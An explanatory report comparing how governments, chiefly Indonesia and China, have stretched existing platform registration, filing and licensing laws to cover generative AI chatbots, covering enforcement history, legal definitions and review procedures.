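# How states have applied existing platform registration and licensing laws to generative AI

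## Platform rules before generative AI, and what changed

Platform registration and licensing laws require the operators of websites, apps and other online services to identify themselves to a state, obtain its permission, or meet certain duties in return for legal protection. Governments wrote most of these laws between the late 1990s and the early 2020s, with news sites, social networks, online shops and search engines in mind. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, reached the general public after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Several governments responded by drawing on laws they already had. Indonesia registers chatbots under its rules for websites and apps, China built on a filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, India's technology ministry issued advisories under its rules for online platforms, and the European Union began considering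 whether ChatGPT is a very large search engine.

### Five instruments

Registration is the least demanding requirement for an operator. The operator gives a state body details of the service and who runs it, usually before launch, and the state lists the service without assessing it. In Indonesia, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 imposes this duty on private "electronic system operators", a category that covers nearly anyone who runs an online service. A foreign company must give the identity of its chairman, the number of its users in Indonesia and the value of its transactions there, and must appoint a contact person in the country, according to *Indonesia* (2021), a critical legal analysis by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. If a service never registers, the state can order access blocking, which makes the site or app unreachable from inside the country.

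Filing, *bei'an* in Chinese, began as a very similar procedure. Under the *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000) of China's State Council, the operator of a non-commercial website sent the telecommunications authority the site's address, a description of the service and the responsible person's name. If the papers were complete, the authority had to accept the filing and issue a number, which the operator displayed on the home page. The authorities published the names of everyone who had filed. An operator who failed to file and then refused to correct this faced an order to shut the site, so the state gained a list on which every lawful site had to appear. Chinese officials have since greatly expanded the procedure. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from a German research institute on China, describes the review of public chatbots that grew out of algorithm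 filing as "a de-facto licensing regime".

A licence proper is state permission, granted on conditions, without which a service may not lawfully operate. The Chinese decree of 2000 required commercial websites to have one. Authorities had 60 days to approve or refuse an application and had to give reasons for a refusal. In grave cases they could cancel the licence of an operator who failed to stop and report banned content, so the state could block a service before it launched or shut it down later. Singapore extended its broadcasting licences to news websites. In 2013 its Media Development Authority moved popular news sites from an automatic class licence under the Broadcasting Act to individual licences. The rules, set out in the agency's *Online news sites to be placed on a more consistent licensing framework* (2013), applied to sites that published at least one article a week on Singapore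 affairs and drew visits from 50,000 unique IP addresses in the country each month. Licensees had to post a $50,000 bond, the sum already required of niche TV broadcasters, and remove content within 24 hours of a direction. Singapore was thus adapting broadcasting law to websites a decade before chatbots raised a similar problem for laws written for websites.

Under designation, the regulator decides that a service has crossed a legal threshold and so owes extra duties, without the operator applying. In April 2021, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) designated online malls with domestic sales of at least 300 billion yen a year and app stores with at least 200 billion. Clifford Chance's *Japan's digital platform regulations* (2021) lists six companies, including Amazon Japan, Rakuten and Google; METI counts five providers, apparently because it treats Apple and its iTunes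 subsidiary as one. Each must give notice before changing its terms, disclose how it uses the data it collects, and send the ministry a yearly report with a self-assessment, as METI's *Making the Digital Market Easier to Use* explains. The ministry then publishes its own assessment. Designation gives it a short list of the most important firms and regular information from them.

An advisory is a ministry's written statement of what it expects under existing rules. It involves no form or threshold, and lawyers may disagree about whether it binds anyone. On 7 May 2021 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote to all social media platforms about false news on the coronavirus. Its *Advisory to Curb False News / Misinformation on Corona Virus* (2021) "urged" them to remove such posts as a priority, run awareness campaigns and promote authentic information. It named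 no penalty, but it reminded the platforms that they were intermediaries under the Information Technology Act 2000 and owed "due diligence" under rules that rest on section 79, which protects them from liability for what their users post. The reminder was in effect a threat, because a platform that ignored the advisory could not be sure of keeping that protection.

### Other people's content

An intermediary is a service that carries or hosts other people's content. A safe harbour protects it from liability for that content if it meets set duties. The idea goes back to American lawsuits against online discussion boards, in which courts had to decide whether such a service was more like a telephone company, which has little control over what people say on its lines, or a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) recounts that Congress settled the question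 in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and a service keeps its protection if it screens out material it considers objectionable.

Section 230 attaches almost no conditions to platforms' protection from liability for user content. Other states attach some, which gives them leverage over platforms. A host in the European Union generally keeps its protection if it removes illegal material once it knows of it. ARTICLE 19 objects that Indonesia also requires a platform to hand over user data on request to avoid liability for what users post. International experts on free expression took the opposite position in a 2011 joint declaration, which said that nobody who merely provides technical internet services should be liable for content that others generate.

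These rules assume that an identifiable operator runs the service and that the service carries material made by users or publishers. The first assumption makes registration useful. The second matters a great deal in some laws and hardly at all in others. The Chinese decree of 2000 made operators guarantee that the information they provided was lawful, and forbade them to produce banned material as well as to spread it. Indonesia's regulation covers anyone who runs a system for processing, displaying or sharing electronic information. Neither law depends on who wrote the content, but a safe harbour does. Chatbots therefore fit fairly easily into registration laws but are hard to fit into intermediary law.

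### Where generative AI fits badly

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. It defines hosting as storing information that a user provides and asks the service to store. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) discusses an argument by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues that a chatbot's answers cannot meet this definition, because users request the text but the model produces it. They rely on a 2011 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a host can lose its status merely by promoting what its users posted; a service that composes the material is even less neutral. The argument does not cover the whole service, though. Users provide their prompts and ask ChatGPT to store the instructions for customised versions of it, so ChatGPT may well be a host for what users type but not for its answers.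 *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) also treats tools that create content as probably outside the Act.

Mixed cases are harder to classify, such as when a user posts an image made with a social network's built-in generator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hacker and colleagues regard the user and platform as joint providers of the image, which in their view takes it outside the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reads the Online Safety Act 2023 the opposite way, and its *AI chatbots and online regulation* treats AI-generated material that users share with one another like any other user content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the bot and no other users, the bot does not search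 several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. If the same bot can search the web, the Act covers it as a search service, but the images it makes without searching mostly remain outside the Act.

Platform companies have noticed the gap too. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found that platforms rely heavily on existing laws whose definitions predate the technology, so rules for AI content differ widely between platforms. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a worldwide survey of misinformation rules, describes a shift in the debate from platforms as channels for what users say to AI tools as possible makers of harmful content. Much of the legislation still describes platforms as channels.

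A second difficulty is that a registry entry describes the service, which is the app, website or programming interface people use. The operator can change the model behind it, the trained system stored as a large set of numbers called weights, without altering anything a visitor sees. The best evidence comes from resellers, which pass customers' requests on to models run by other companies. Flagship models cost more than budget ones, so a reseller has a reason to advertise a flagship model and quietly supply a budget one, as *KBF* (2026) points out. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) brings together measurements that have documented silent downgrades and switches.

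Auditors can, with effort, detect when a provider substitutes a cheaper model. *KBF* detected all 155 cost-saving substitutions it tested across 16 commercial services, with no false alarms on the 16 unswitched controls, but it needed an official copy of the model for comparison. Partial switching is harder to detect. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), no single answer reveals it, and honest providers complicate detection because they run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions. Rival tests that tolerated this honest variation had no power to detect a provider that replaced a tenth of the answers in a batch of 200. By contrast, the Chinese decree of 2000 required operators to report a new address or a new type of service 30 days ahead, a rule suited to changes that an official can confirm by visiting the site.

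One model can power thousands of services, mostly run by people who did not train it. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it, a user such as a bank puts it to work, and a recipient is affected by it. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not where it will be used, and the bank may not know about the failures. Platform law typically holds one party, the public-facing operator, responsible for everything.

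Courts and regulators have already had to decide which part of the AI supply chain to apply the law to. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Chinese chatbot app AlienChat, whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the app rather than the underlying model because it found that components the developers had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, GPT-3.5, and let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. The order applied to the service, although the data may have stayed embedded in the model. Legal vocabulary does not help much in deciding between model and system. In their review of academic papers and official documents, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43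 of models.

### One developer, four acts

It is easier to compare legal regimes by asking which of a hypothetical developer's activities each one covers. The developer trains one model and does four things with it. It runs a public chatbot. It sells access through a programming interface (API) so that other companies can build the model into their products. It uses the model internally, for example to write software. It also publishes the weights, so others can download, change and run this "open-weight" model without the developer.

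Generative AI departs from the assumptions behind older platform rules in different ways, depending on how it is deployed. A chatbot has an operator and an address but carries little third-party content. When a developer offers a model through an API, the public uses a customer's service and may never learn the developer's name. A model used only inside an organization has an operator but no public users. Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer no longer operates the versions they run.

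The EU, by comparison, has a law written for AI models. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, which explains the Act's rules on general-purpose models, a developer can place a model on the market through an API, as a direct download or inside its own product, and the duties for models apply in each case. Purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, are always to meet the relevant obligations. The duties therefore cover three of the four acts and much internal use.

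### Why governments used the law they had

Existing platform laws were already in force, an agency administered them, and they carried a sanction operators had learned to take seriously. New laws take longer to apply. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 and set the requirements for one large group of high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. It has since moved that date to December 2027, and to August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

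Britain is a useful comparison because its regulator declined to stretch its existing powers to cover generative AI. In February 2026 Ofcom said that it could act only on harms the Online Safety Act covers, with the powers it has, and that any change was up to Government and Parliament. The following month Hanson and Levitt (2026), in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, conceded for the government that the Act had "an uneven application" to generative AI, and proposed giving ministers a power to bring the missing services under it. The bill containing the proposal became law on 29 April (Osborne Clarke, *Online Safety*). On 8 December, ten months after Ofcom's statement, the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to close the gap (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

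Defenders of reusing existing rules can point to that timeline. A broadly worded rule lets an agency act in the week a problem appears, and officials can usually say they are demanding nothing new. Singapore's Media Development Authority said in 2013 that the sites were already subject to the same content standards and that the licence only made those standards clearer.

Critics object to this breadth. ARTICLE 19 argues that the Indonesian definition extends the government's powers to virtually anyone who does anything online. The definition came from a minister, who also left the government sole authority to decide what disturbs public order. International human rights law treats a duty to register as an interference with free expression, so the state must show that the duty has a clear legal basis, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The experts' 2011 declaration went further, holding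 that states cannot simply transfer rules for telephony or broadcasting to the internet, which needs rules designed for it. That reasoning applies fairly easily to chatbots, though the signatories did not have them in mind.

The strength of the overreach charge depends on the wording of the old rule. If a rule covers anyone who runs an electronic system, its plain text includes chatbots, and the real complaint is that the rule was too broad from the start, as ARTICLE 19 argued in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If a rule covers the hosting of other people's content, an official who applies it to a chatbot's own answers has exceeded what the legislature approved, and the company has grounds to challenge the decision in court. Advisories are the most open to the charge because a ministry can quickly extend them to a new technology without a vote by the legislature.

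## Indonesia: registering chatbots as electronic system operators

The plain wording of Indonesia's registration rule covers chatbots, so officials could apply it to ChatGPT without a new legal theory, but they were slow to do so. The communications ministry (Kominfo until 2024, Komdigi since) issued Regulation 5/2020 in November 2020 and began enforcing it in July 2022. In February 2023 a senior official said that ChatGPT might have to register. The ministry sent OpenAI a formal notice in November 2025. By then it had already blocked several well-known services for failing to register and later unblocked them.

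### Who has to register

The regulation applies widely because it defines a few terms broadly. The English translation of the Ministry of Communication and Informatics' *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020* (2020) defines electronic information as any processed data, whether text, voice or image, that means something to people able to understand it. An electronic system is a set of devices and procedures that prepares, processes, analyses, stores, displays or transmits such information. An operator is anyone, from an individual to a company, who provides, manages or runs such a system for their own needs or for other people's.

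A chatbot meets all of this without strain, since it processes and displays text that people can read, and a company runs it.

Article 2 limits the duty to register to private operators that another ministry already supervises by law, and to those with a portal, site or app that serves at least one of six purposes.

| Purpose in Article 2 | How it could apply to a chatbot | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Offering or trading goods and services | The operator offers a subscription, or lets users shop through the bot | Loose; the wording suits online shops |
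| Financial transaction services | The bot would have to handle payments | Poor |
| Sending paid digital content to users' devices | Subscribers pay for text and images | Good for paid plans, none for free use |
| Communication services, including "online conversation" | People converse with the bot, though not with one another | Doubtful |
| Search engines, and services providing text, images, audio, video or games | The bot answers in text or images and may search the web | Good, paid or free |
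| Processing personal data to serve the public in electronic transactions | The operator keeps accounts and bills subscribers | Good where users have accounts |

The closest match is the purpose that covers search engines and the supply of information (the translation uses "procurement", which must mean provision). It does not require payment, and because it lists images and video alongside writing, it covers image generators as well as chatbots. Officials in 2023 relied instead on the idea of a paid service, which is a weaker basis because it would exclude free chatbots.

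Of the hypothetical developer's four activities, running the public chatbot clearly requires registration. Selling API access probably does too, because the regulation treats businesses as users, although most of the six purposes describe consumer-facing activities. A company that runs a model only for its own staff is an operator under the definition, but none of the listed purposes clearly fits it. A site that offers weights for download looks like a portal supplying digital content, and an individual who runs a downloaded copy for others could also be an operator.

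Under Article 4, a foreign operator must register if it does any of three things: provides a service in Indonesia, does business there, or has a system that people there use. It does not need to have an office in the country. *Foreign Electronic System Operator Registration* (2026), by the Indonesian law firm Makarim & Taira S., warns clients that the duty can apply to businesses that operate entirely offshore, and that the ministry has actively enforced it in recent years. Operators must also register before anyone uses the system, so on a strict reading OpenAI was in breach from the first day someone in Indonesia used ChatGPT.

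### What registration involves

Most of the form describes a website. The operator gives the system's name, sector, web address and server address, briefly explains its business model and function, and states which personal data it processes and where it keeps them. Foreign operators also provide the company details and figures on Indonesian users and transactions that ARTICLE 19 criticised, along with a sworn translation of their incorporation papers. No field covers what the underlying model can do.

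The operator also declares that it will meet its legal duties on information security, protect personal data and test its system. An earlier version of the rules required operators to prove their information security with a certificate under the international standard ISO 27001. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2021) noted that a checkbox on the ministry's portal had replaced the certificate. Once the form is complete, the minister issues a registration number and adds the operator to a public list.

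Article 5 obliges operators to report any change in what they have declared, but a change of model need not alter a single entry.

The sanctions in Article 7 are, oddly, harsher for operators that never register than for those that register with false information. The only sanction for never registering is access blocking. An operator that registered but gave false information, or failed to report a change, first gets a written warning and then a temporary suspension. The ministry blocks it and cancels its registration only if it still gives no confirmation within seven days. In practice, officials have softened the sanctions by sending letters before they block anyone. In each case the minister must restore access once the operator complies.

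### Content, takedown and data

Article 9 also requires every private operator to ensure that its system neither contains prohibited information nor helps to spread it. Information is prohibited if it breaks any Indonesian law, if it causes public anxiety and disturbs public order, or if it shows people how to reach other prohibited material. A chatbot's instructions for getting around a website block would seem to fall into the last category. The penalty is again blocking, even for registered operators. The ministry temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 over sexual images, not a failure to register.

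This duty suits a website much better than a chatbot. A site's operator can search its pages for banned material and delete it, but a chatbot has no stock of finished answers to search. Its operator can train the model to refuse and can filter its output, which makes a banned answer less likely but cannot rule it out. No chatbot developer could therefore be certain of meeting the duty to "ensure" if it is taken literally.

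Article 11 exempts operators of user-generated content, such as social networks, from liability for prohibited content if they meet the general content duties, run a reporting system, take the material down and identify the user who uploaded it. The exemption looks circular, since one of its conditions is having kept prohibited content out. Chatbots probably do not qualify, because when ChatGPT writes an answer there is no uploader for OpenAI to identify. OpenAI could reply that the definition of user-generated content also covers services where users merely view information, but the conditions of the exemption make little sense without an uploader. A chatbot's operator may therefore owe the content duties in full and have no safe harbour for the chatbot's answers.

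The takedown rules are similarly hard to apply to chatbots. An operator has 24 hours to comply with a takedown order, or four hours if the ministry treats the matter as urgent. A social media platform can comply by deleting a post, but a chatbot operator often has nothing to delete unless a user has published the conversation. It would have to add a filter or retrain the model, which may be hard to do well in four hours.

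The regulation may affect chatbot users most through its rules on access to data. When an operator registers, it guarantees the authorities access to its system and data for monitoring and law enforcement. The regulation divides the data into classes. Traffic data shows who connected to what and when, while subscriber information covers names, addresses and payment details. Communication content is anything a user sends or receives through the service, which for a chatbot means both prompts and answers. Another class covers sensitive matters such as health, sexual life and political views, which people discuss with chatbots, often at length and under their own accounts. The same access rule would expose far less about users of a hotel's booking site.

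Access to the "system" could mean more than access to logs. The definition covers devices and procedures, and a trained model is arguably one of them. But the drafters were writing a rule for social networks and online shops in 2020 and probably did not have model weights in mind, so the ministry's authority to request them would be uncertain.

### The blocks of 2022

The sanction for not registering is blocking, so the duty means little unless companies believe the ministry will use it. At first they had reason to doubt that it would. The first deadline was 24 May 2021, but ARTICLE 19 recorded that the ministry postponed it that day for six months because the online portal was not ready. The deadline that finally took effect was 20 July 2022. Shortly before it, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported in *Deadline for private electronic system operators registration* (2022) that officials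 had promised to talk to companies rather than block them at once, and it considered it unclear how firm the ministry would be.

Several of the largest platforms filed to register around the deadline. According to *Kewajiban pendaftaran PSE Google FB Twitter diberi waktu sebulan*, a report by Indonesia's state news agency, ANTARA, Google filed its papers by hand on 20 July because of trouble with the portal. Hundreds of others, including Indonesian banks, did the same, and the ministry gave them a month to finish the process.

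At the end of July the ministry began to block companies that had not registered. Users in the technical forum thread *Sites blocked due to PSE Regulations (Indonesia)* reported that the game stores Steam, Epic Games and Origin and the payment service PayPal were blocked. They found the block on most mobile networks and some home connections, while other internet providers had yet to apply it. The ministry's list already had an entry for PayPal, which the ministry had suspended. The forum users thought an impostor had filed it with junk data. If they were right, the ministry had accepted a false registration, which suggests it was not checking submissions closely.

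The blocks were brief, but they cut people off from money in their PayPal accounts and drew loud complaints from gamers. The ministry reopened PayPal after about a day so users could withdraw their balances. It restored Steam in early August, after its owner had moved to register.

The threat had force despite the quick reversal. The ministry lifted its block on PayPal before the company had complied, because the block was hurting Indonesians, but the companies registered, as the ministry had wanted. Blocking seems to work when a service has many Indonesian customers whom its owner does not want to lose, but the ministry cannot keep a block up for long because it hurts those same customers. ChatGPT's popularity would increase both the pressure on OpenAI to register and the pressure on the ministry to lift a block.

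### ChatGPT

In early February 2023, OpenAI started selling ChatGPT Plus for 20 dollars a month. On 23 February, Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, then the ministry's director general for applications and informatics, told reporters that his office was watching the service. According to Tempo's *Indonesian Kominfo Talks of ChatGPT and PSE Regulations* (2023), he said the ministry would write to OpenAI if the company was targeting the Indonesian market, and ChatGPT would have to register if it fell into one of the six categories or charged its users. He admitted that he had not looked into it further. *ChatGPT must register in Indonesia or face ban, IT Ministry says*, published by the news site Coconuts, reported that an official tied the duty to revenue earned from Indonesia.

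Only the part about the six categories comes directly from the regulation. Under Article 4, it is enough that people in Indonesia use a foreign company's system, even if the company does not target the country or earn anything there. Semuel may have been describing the ministry's priorities rather than the law. The ministry cannot pursue every website, so it makes sense to focus on those that earn money or market themselves in Indonesia. But his remarks gave OpenAI reason to think that a free chatbot with no Indonesian sales effort could wait to register.

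By 2025 the ministry, now called Komdigi, was sending letters in batches. In May it warned 36 electronic system operators (PSE, in the Indonesian abbreviation) to register or update their data (Febiola 2025, *Indonesia targets 36 unregistered private PSE for possible ban*). By 17 June all but seven had responded (VOI, *Komdigi Returns To Commemorating 7 PSEs That Have Not Fulfilled Registration Obligations*).

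In November, the ministry notified OpenAI that it had to register. *Indonesia threatens to block 25 electronic system providers* (Fajriadi, 2025) lists the operators notified, including Cloudflare, Dropbox, Duolingo, Marriott, the Wikimedia Foundation, a skincare brand and several small Indonesian sites. OpenAI is the only AI developer on the list. Its entry names the website chatgpt.com and the ChatGPT app, but not the API through which other companies use the same models. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of supervising the digital space, said that operators who still failed to register could lose access to the Indonesian market. Two years and nine months after Semuel's remarks, the ministry no longer referred to targeting or payment. It cited Articles 2 and 4 and asked OpenAI to register, as it had asked the hotel chains to do.

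The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, received such a letter but had not registered by late February 2026, and the ministry restricted auth.wikimedia.org, where users log in. Wikimedia then submitted its documents, and the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the first stage was complete (RRI's *Following Indonesian Regulations, Wikimedia Finally Enters the PSE Registration*). The ministry confirmed the registration on 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs confirmed Wikimedia's registration*. This was a more careful use of the power than in 2022, because blocking logins put pressure on an organisation that depends on volunteer editors but left its articles readable. The equivalent for ChatGPT would be to block logins, which would cut users off from their paid plans and saved conversations.

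Public reports leave it unclear whether OpenAI has registered. On 1 July 2026 the ministry announced that it had instructed another 25 operators to comply with registration requirements (MLex, *Indonesia instructs 25 digital platforms to comply with registration requirements*, 2026). Two days later 22 of them had still not done so, and the ministry gave them until 13 July (Untari, *Komdigi Beri Peringatan Terakhir, 22 PSE Terancam Diblokir di 13 Juli*, 2026). The three that had responded included the fitness app Strava and a company in the InterContinental hotel group, which the ministry had first written to in November and whose case was still open eight months later.

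The ministry sent another 25 letters on 16 September, with a deadline six days later. They went to 23 domestic operators and two foreign ones, in fields such as rail, shipping, online retail and property (Almira, *25 PSE Privat Terancam Diblokir jika Tak Daftar ke Komdigi, Apa Saja?*, 2026). By 28 September seven had still not registered, and the ministry extended their deadline to 1 October (CNN Indonesia, *7 PSE Tak Kunjung Daftar, Komdigi Beri Tenggat Waktu hingga 1 Oktober*, 2026).

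About four-fifths of the operators responded within weeks in May 2025, and nearly three-quarters did in September 2026, so letters alone evidently get most companies to respond. But the deadlines are loosely enforced, and a company that delays can usually expect another letter before it is blocked.

### The tax office got there first

In November 2025, the same month that the communications ministry wrote to OpenAI, the Directorate General of Taxes appointed OpenAI OpCo, LLC to collect value-added tax (VAT) on digital services. The directorate announced the appointment on 28 December in *Pajak Digital Capai RP44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE* (2025). According to ANTARA, OpenAI must charge the tax on what it sells to Indonesian users and pass it on to the state.

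The tax office designates the companies that must collect the tax, much as Japan designates platforms under its rules. The results are easier to measure than those of operator registration. By the end of November 2025, the tax office had designated 254 companies, and 215 of them had collected and paid the tax. By the end of April 2026, the designated companies had brought in 39.94 trillion rupiah, about 2.24 billion dollars, since the scheme began in 2020.

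The tax and registration systems do not appear to be coordinated. The tax office named OpenAI OpCo, LLC, while the communications ministry's list of unregistered operators had OpenAI, L.L.C., a different legal entity. In May 2026 the tax office appointed Strava and the AI companies Kling AI and PLAUD as VAT collectors (Zatnika (2026), in *DGT Appoints Two AI Companies as VAT Collectors for Electronic Commerce*). Within weeks, the ministry was threatening to block Strava as unregistered. An AI company can evidently be appointed to collect tax in Indonesia before it has registered with the ministry.

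Indonesia's tax office removed OpenAI from its list of companies that collect VAT on digital services in the spring of 2026, calling this an administrative adjustment and giving no reason, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*. The removal might mean only that another OpenAI entity now handles Indonesian sales. The tax office added the AI search company Perplexity to the list in April.

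### The objections and the ministry's reply

Critics objected to Regulation 5/2020 well before anyone applied it to a chatbot. On 28 May 2021, a coalition of 25 Indonesian and international human rights organisations wrote to the minister about its effect on free expression and privacy. ARTICLE 19 called on the government to revoke the regulation. It objected that the definitions were too broad, that the penalties were excessive, and that the authorities could access user data without adequate safeguards. It also objected that the contact person a company must appoint could face arbitrary reprisals if the company refused a demand.

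Their case rested partly on how the ministry had used its existing powers. It sent Facebook and Instagram 8,903 requests to remove content in 2018, four times as many as the year before. In 2019 the government slowed or cut internet access in Papua and West Papua during unrest. The Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), an Indonesian digital rights group, and the Alliance of Independent Journalists sued the ministry. In June 2020 a Jakarta administrative court ruled the shutdowns illegal. Five months later the ministry gave itself the power to block any unregistered service in the country.

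The ministry answers that registration protects people. In VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia*, Sabar says it is more than an administrative step and describes it as a matter of digital sovereignty and public protection. He has also argued that it gives people legal certainty about the services they use. Commenting on the Wikimedia case, Meutya appealed to fairness, since local and foreign operators have the same duty.

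The fairness argument is the stronger of these. Indonesian bus companies and clothing shops have to register, and it is hard to see why a much larger American company should not. The public protection argument is less convincing when operators can make their security promises by ticking a box, though knowing who runs a service and how to contact them has some value. The ministry's reply does not really address the critics' main concern, however. ARTICLE 19 worried about the content rules and data access that come with being an operator, rather than the list itself, and these are the parts that fit chatbots worst and expose users the most.

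### Presidential regulations on AI

Indonesia has been working on rules specific to AI. In 2025 the ministry consulted the public on ethics guidelines and a white paper for a national AI roadmap, and it prepared two presidential regulations to give them legal force. In Indonesian law a presidential regulation ranks above a minister's regulation but below a government regulation. The duty to register and the six purposes are both set out in Government Regulation 71 of 2019, which Regulation 5/2020 only implements, so a presidential regulation could not override them, though it could add questions about AI to the registration form. The president also issues government regulations, but would have to amend Regulation 71 in a separate act to exempt chatbots from registering.

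Registration under the older rules has continued. In its latest round, in September 2026, the ministry wrote to 25 operators and relied on Articles 2 and 4 of Regulation 5/2020, as it had in the round that included OpenAI.

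## China: from filing recommendation algorithms to filing generative AI services

China, like Indonesia, applied existing requirements for online services to generative AI. Indonesia asked chatbot operators for the same details it asks of hotel chains. China started from an older filing duty, but its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has since added a much heavier procedure. The written rule requires a provider to complete an online form within ten working days of launching a chatbot. In practice, the provider has to let officials test the chatbot before launch and then wait, often for months, for a filing number.

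### From forums to chatbots

The four sets of rules that led to today's filing all refer to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". CAC rules that took effect on 30 November 2018, which Creemers (2018) translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*, define the phrase. Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives public opinion a channel or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

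The 2018 rules require providers of such services to assess their own security, including the staff who check content, the verification of users' identities, the logs of what users post, and the measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". Before launching a new service, a provider sends a report of the assessment to the local cyberspace office and the police. Officials review the report on paper and can inspect the company if they see a need.

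The filing duty began with the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The provisions dealt mainly with news feeds, search rankings and the software that dispatches delivery riders, but the list of covered technologies in Article 2 begins with "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms. Under Article 24, a provider whose service has public opinion properties must report its name, the form of its service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication "within 10 working days of providing services". Article 25 gives the authorities 30 working days to issue a filing number if the papers are complete. China had used the same design for websites since 2000.

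The online filing system opened on the day the provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty filings, which disclosed very little. For example, Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, quote the entry for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo, which adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies them by an "interaction rate coefficient". They learned from the system's user manual that companies told the regulator more than the public saw, including the name and source of every data set used in training. They found no sign that companies had to hand over code. They also mention a report that staff of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, resorted to metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC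 officials at a meeting.

The third set of rules covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using machine learning to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) date from 25 November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their definition of deep synthesis already included "question-and-answer dialogues". Article 19 requires providers to file under the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, according to the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The article also requires filing by "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, which would include the hypothetical developer that sells API access.

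Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, requires providers whose services have the public opinion properties to "carry out security assessments in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", so a Chinese chatbot company cannot argue that it merely carries what others write. Whether a chatbot company can argue this is a difficult question in European intermediary law.

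### How the heavier procedure grew

Article 17 requires providers to assess security under "relevant state provisions" without naming those provisions or creating a new procedure, and this vagueness gave the CAC room to act. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, reconstructs what followed. It draws on official documents, Chinese legal commentary and spring 2024 interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

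An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures referred to the 2018 security assessment, and that summer some lawyers called the emerging review "security assessment 2.0". The final text removed the direct reference and the police left the process, but the CAC continued to review models. Lawyers began to describe a "dual registration system", in which the new filing for generative AI ran alongside the old one for algorithms. The CAC did little to publicize the change. Its clearest hint was that it listed filed generative AI services in separate announcements and left them off the algorithm registry's website. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

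A company typically files its algorithm first, which is largely a formality. If the product is open to the public, the company then files the service through the cyberspace office of its province. It submits its security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that officials or their contractors can try the model. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it, sometimes several times.

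Bit Wise's informants disagreed on some points, such as whether provincial offices run the tests or only forward the papers, but later accounts support the main outline. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the law firm Fangda Partners, describes "dual filing" as the standard requirement for generative AI products. In *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio advises applicants to keep test accounts stable and a technician on call, and warns that reviews stall when the product lacks a control that the paperwork describes. Sabio's employer sells help with filing and has some interest in making it look hard, but the advice matches what the lawyers said two years earlier.

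### Three procedures

The CAC later added a lighter route for companies that build on someone else's model. If an application directly calls a model that has already passed the filing (*bei'an*), the local cyberspace office registers the application (*dengji*) and nobody reviews the model again.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of recommendation or synthesis algorithms with public opinion properties, and their technical supporters | Companies offering the public a model that they trained, fine-tuned or host themselves | Companies whose application calls a filed model without changing it |
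| Office | The CAC's national online system | Provincial office, then the national CAC | Local cyberspace office |
| What they submit | Description of the service and algorithm, data sources, self-assessment, text for publication | Details of the model and training data, safety assessment with test results, user agreement, labelling rules, keyword list, test questions, test accounts | Details of the application and its controls; no single national checklist |
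| Time | Within 10 working days after launch; 30 working days for a decision | Before launch; usually two to five months, with no fixed limit | Usually two to three months |

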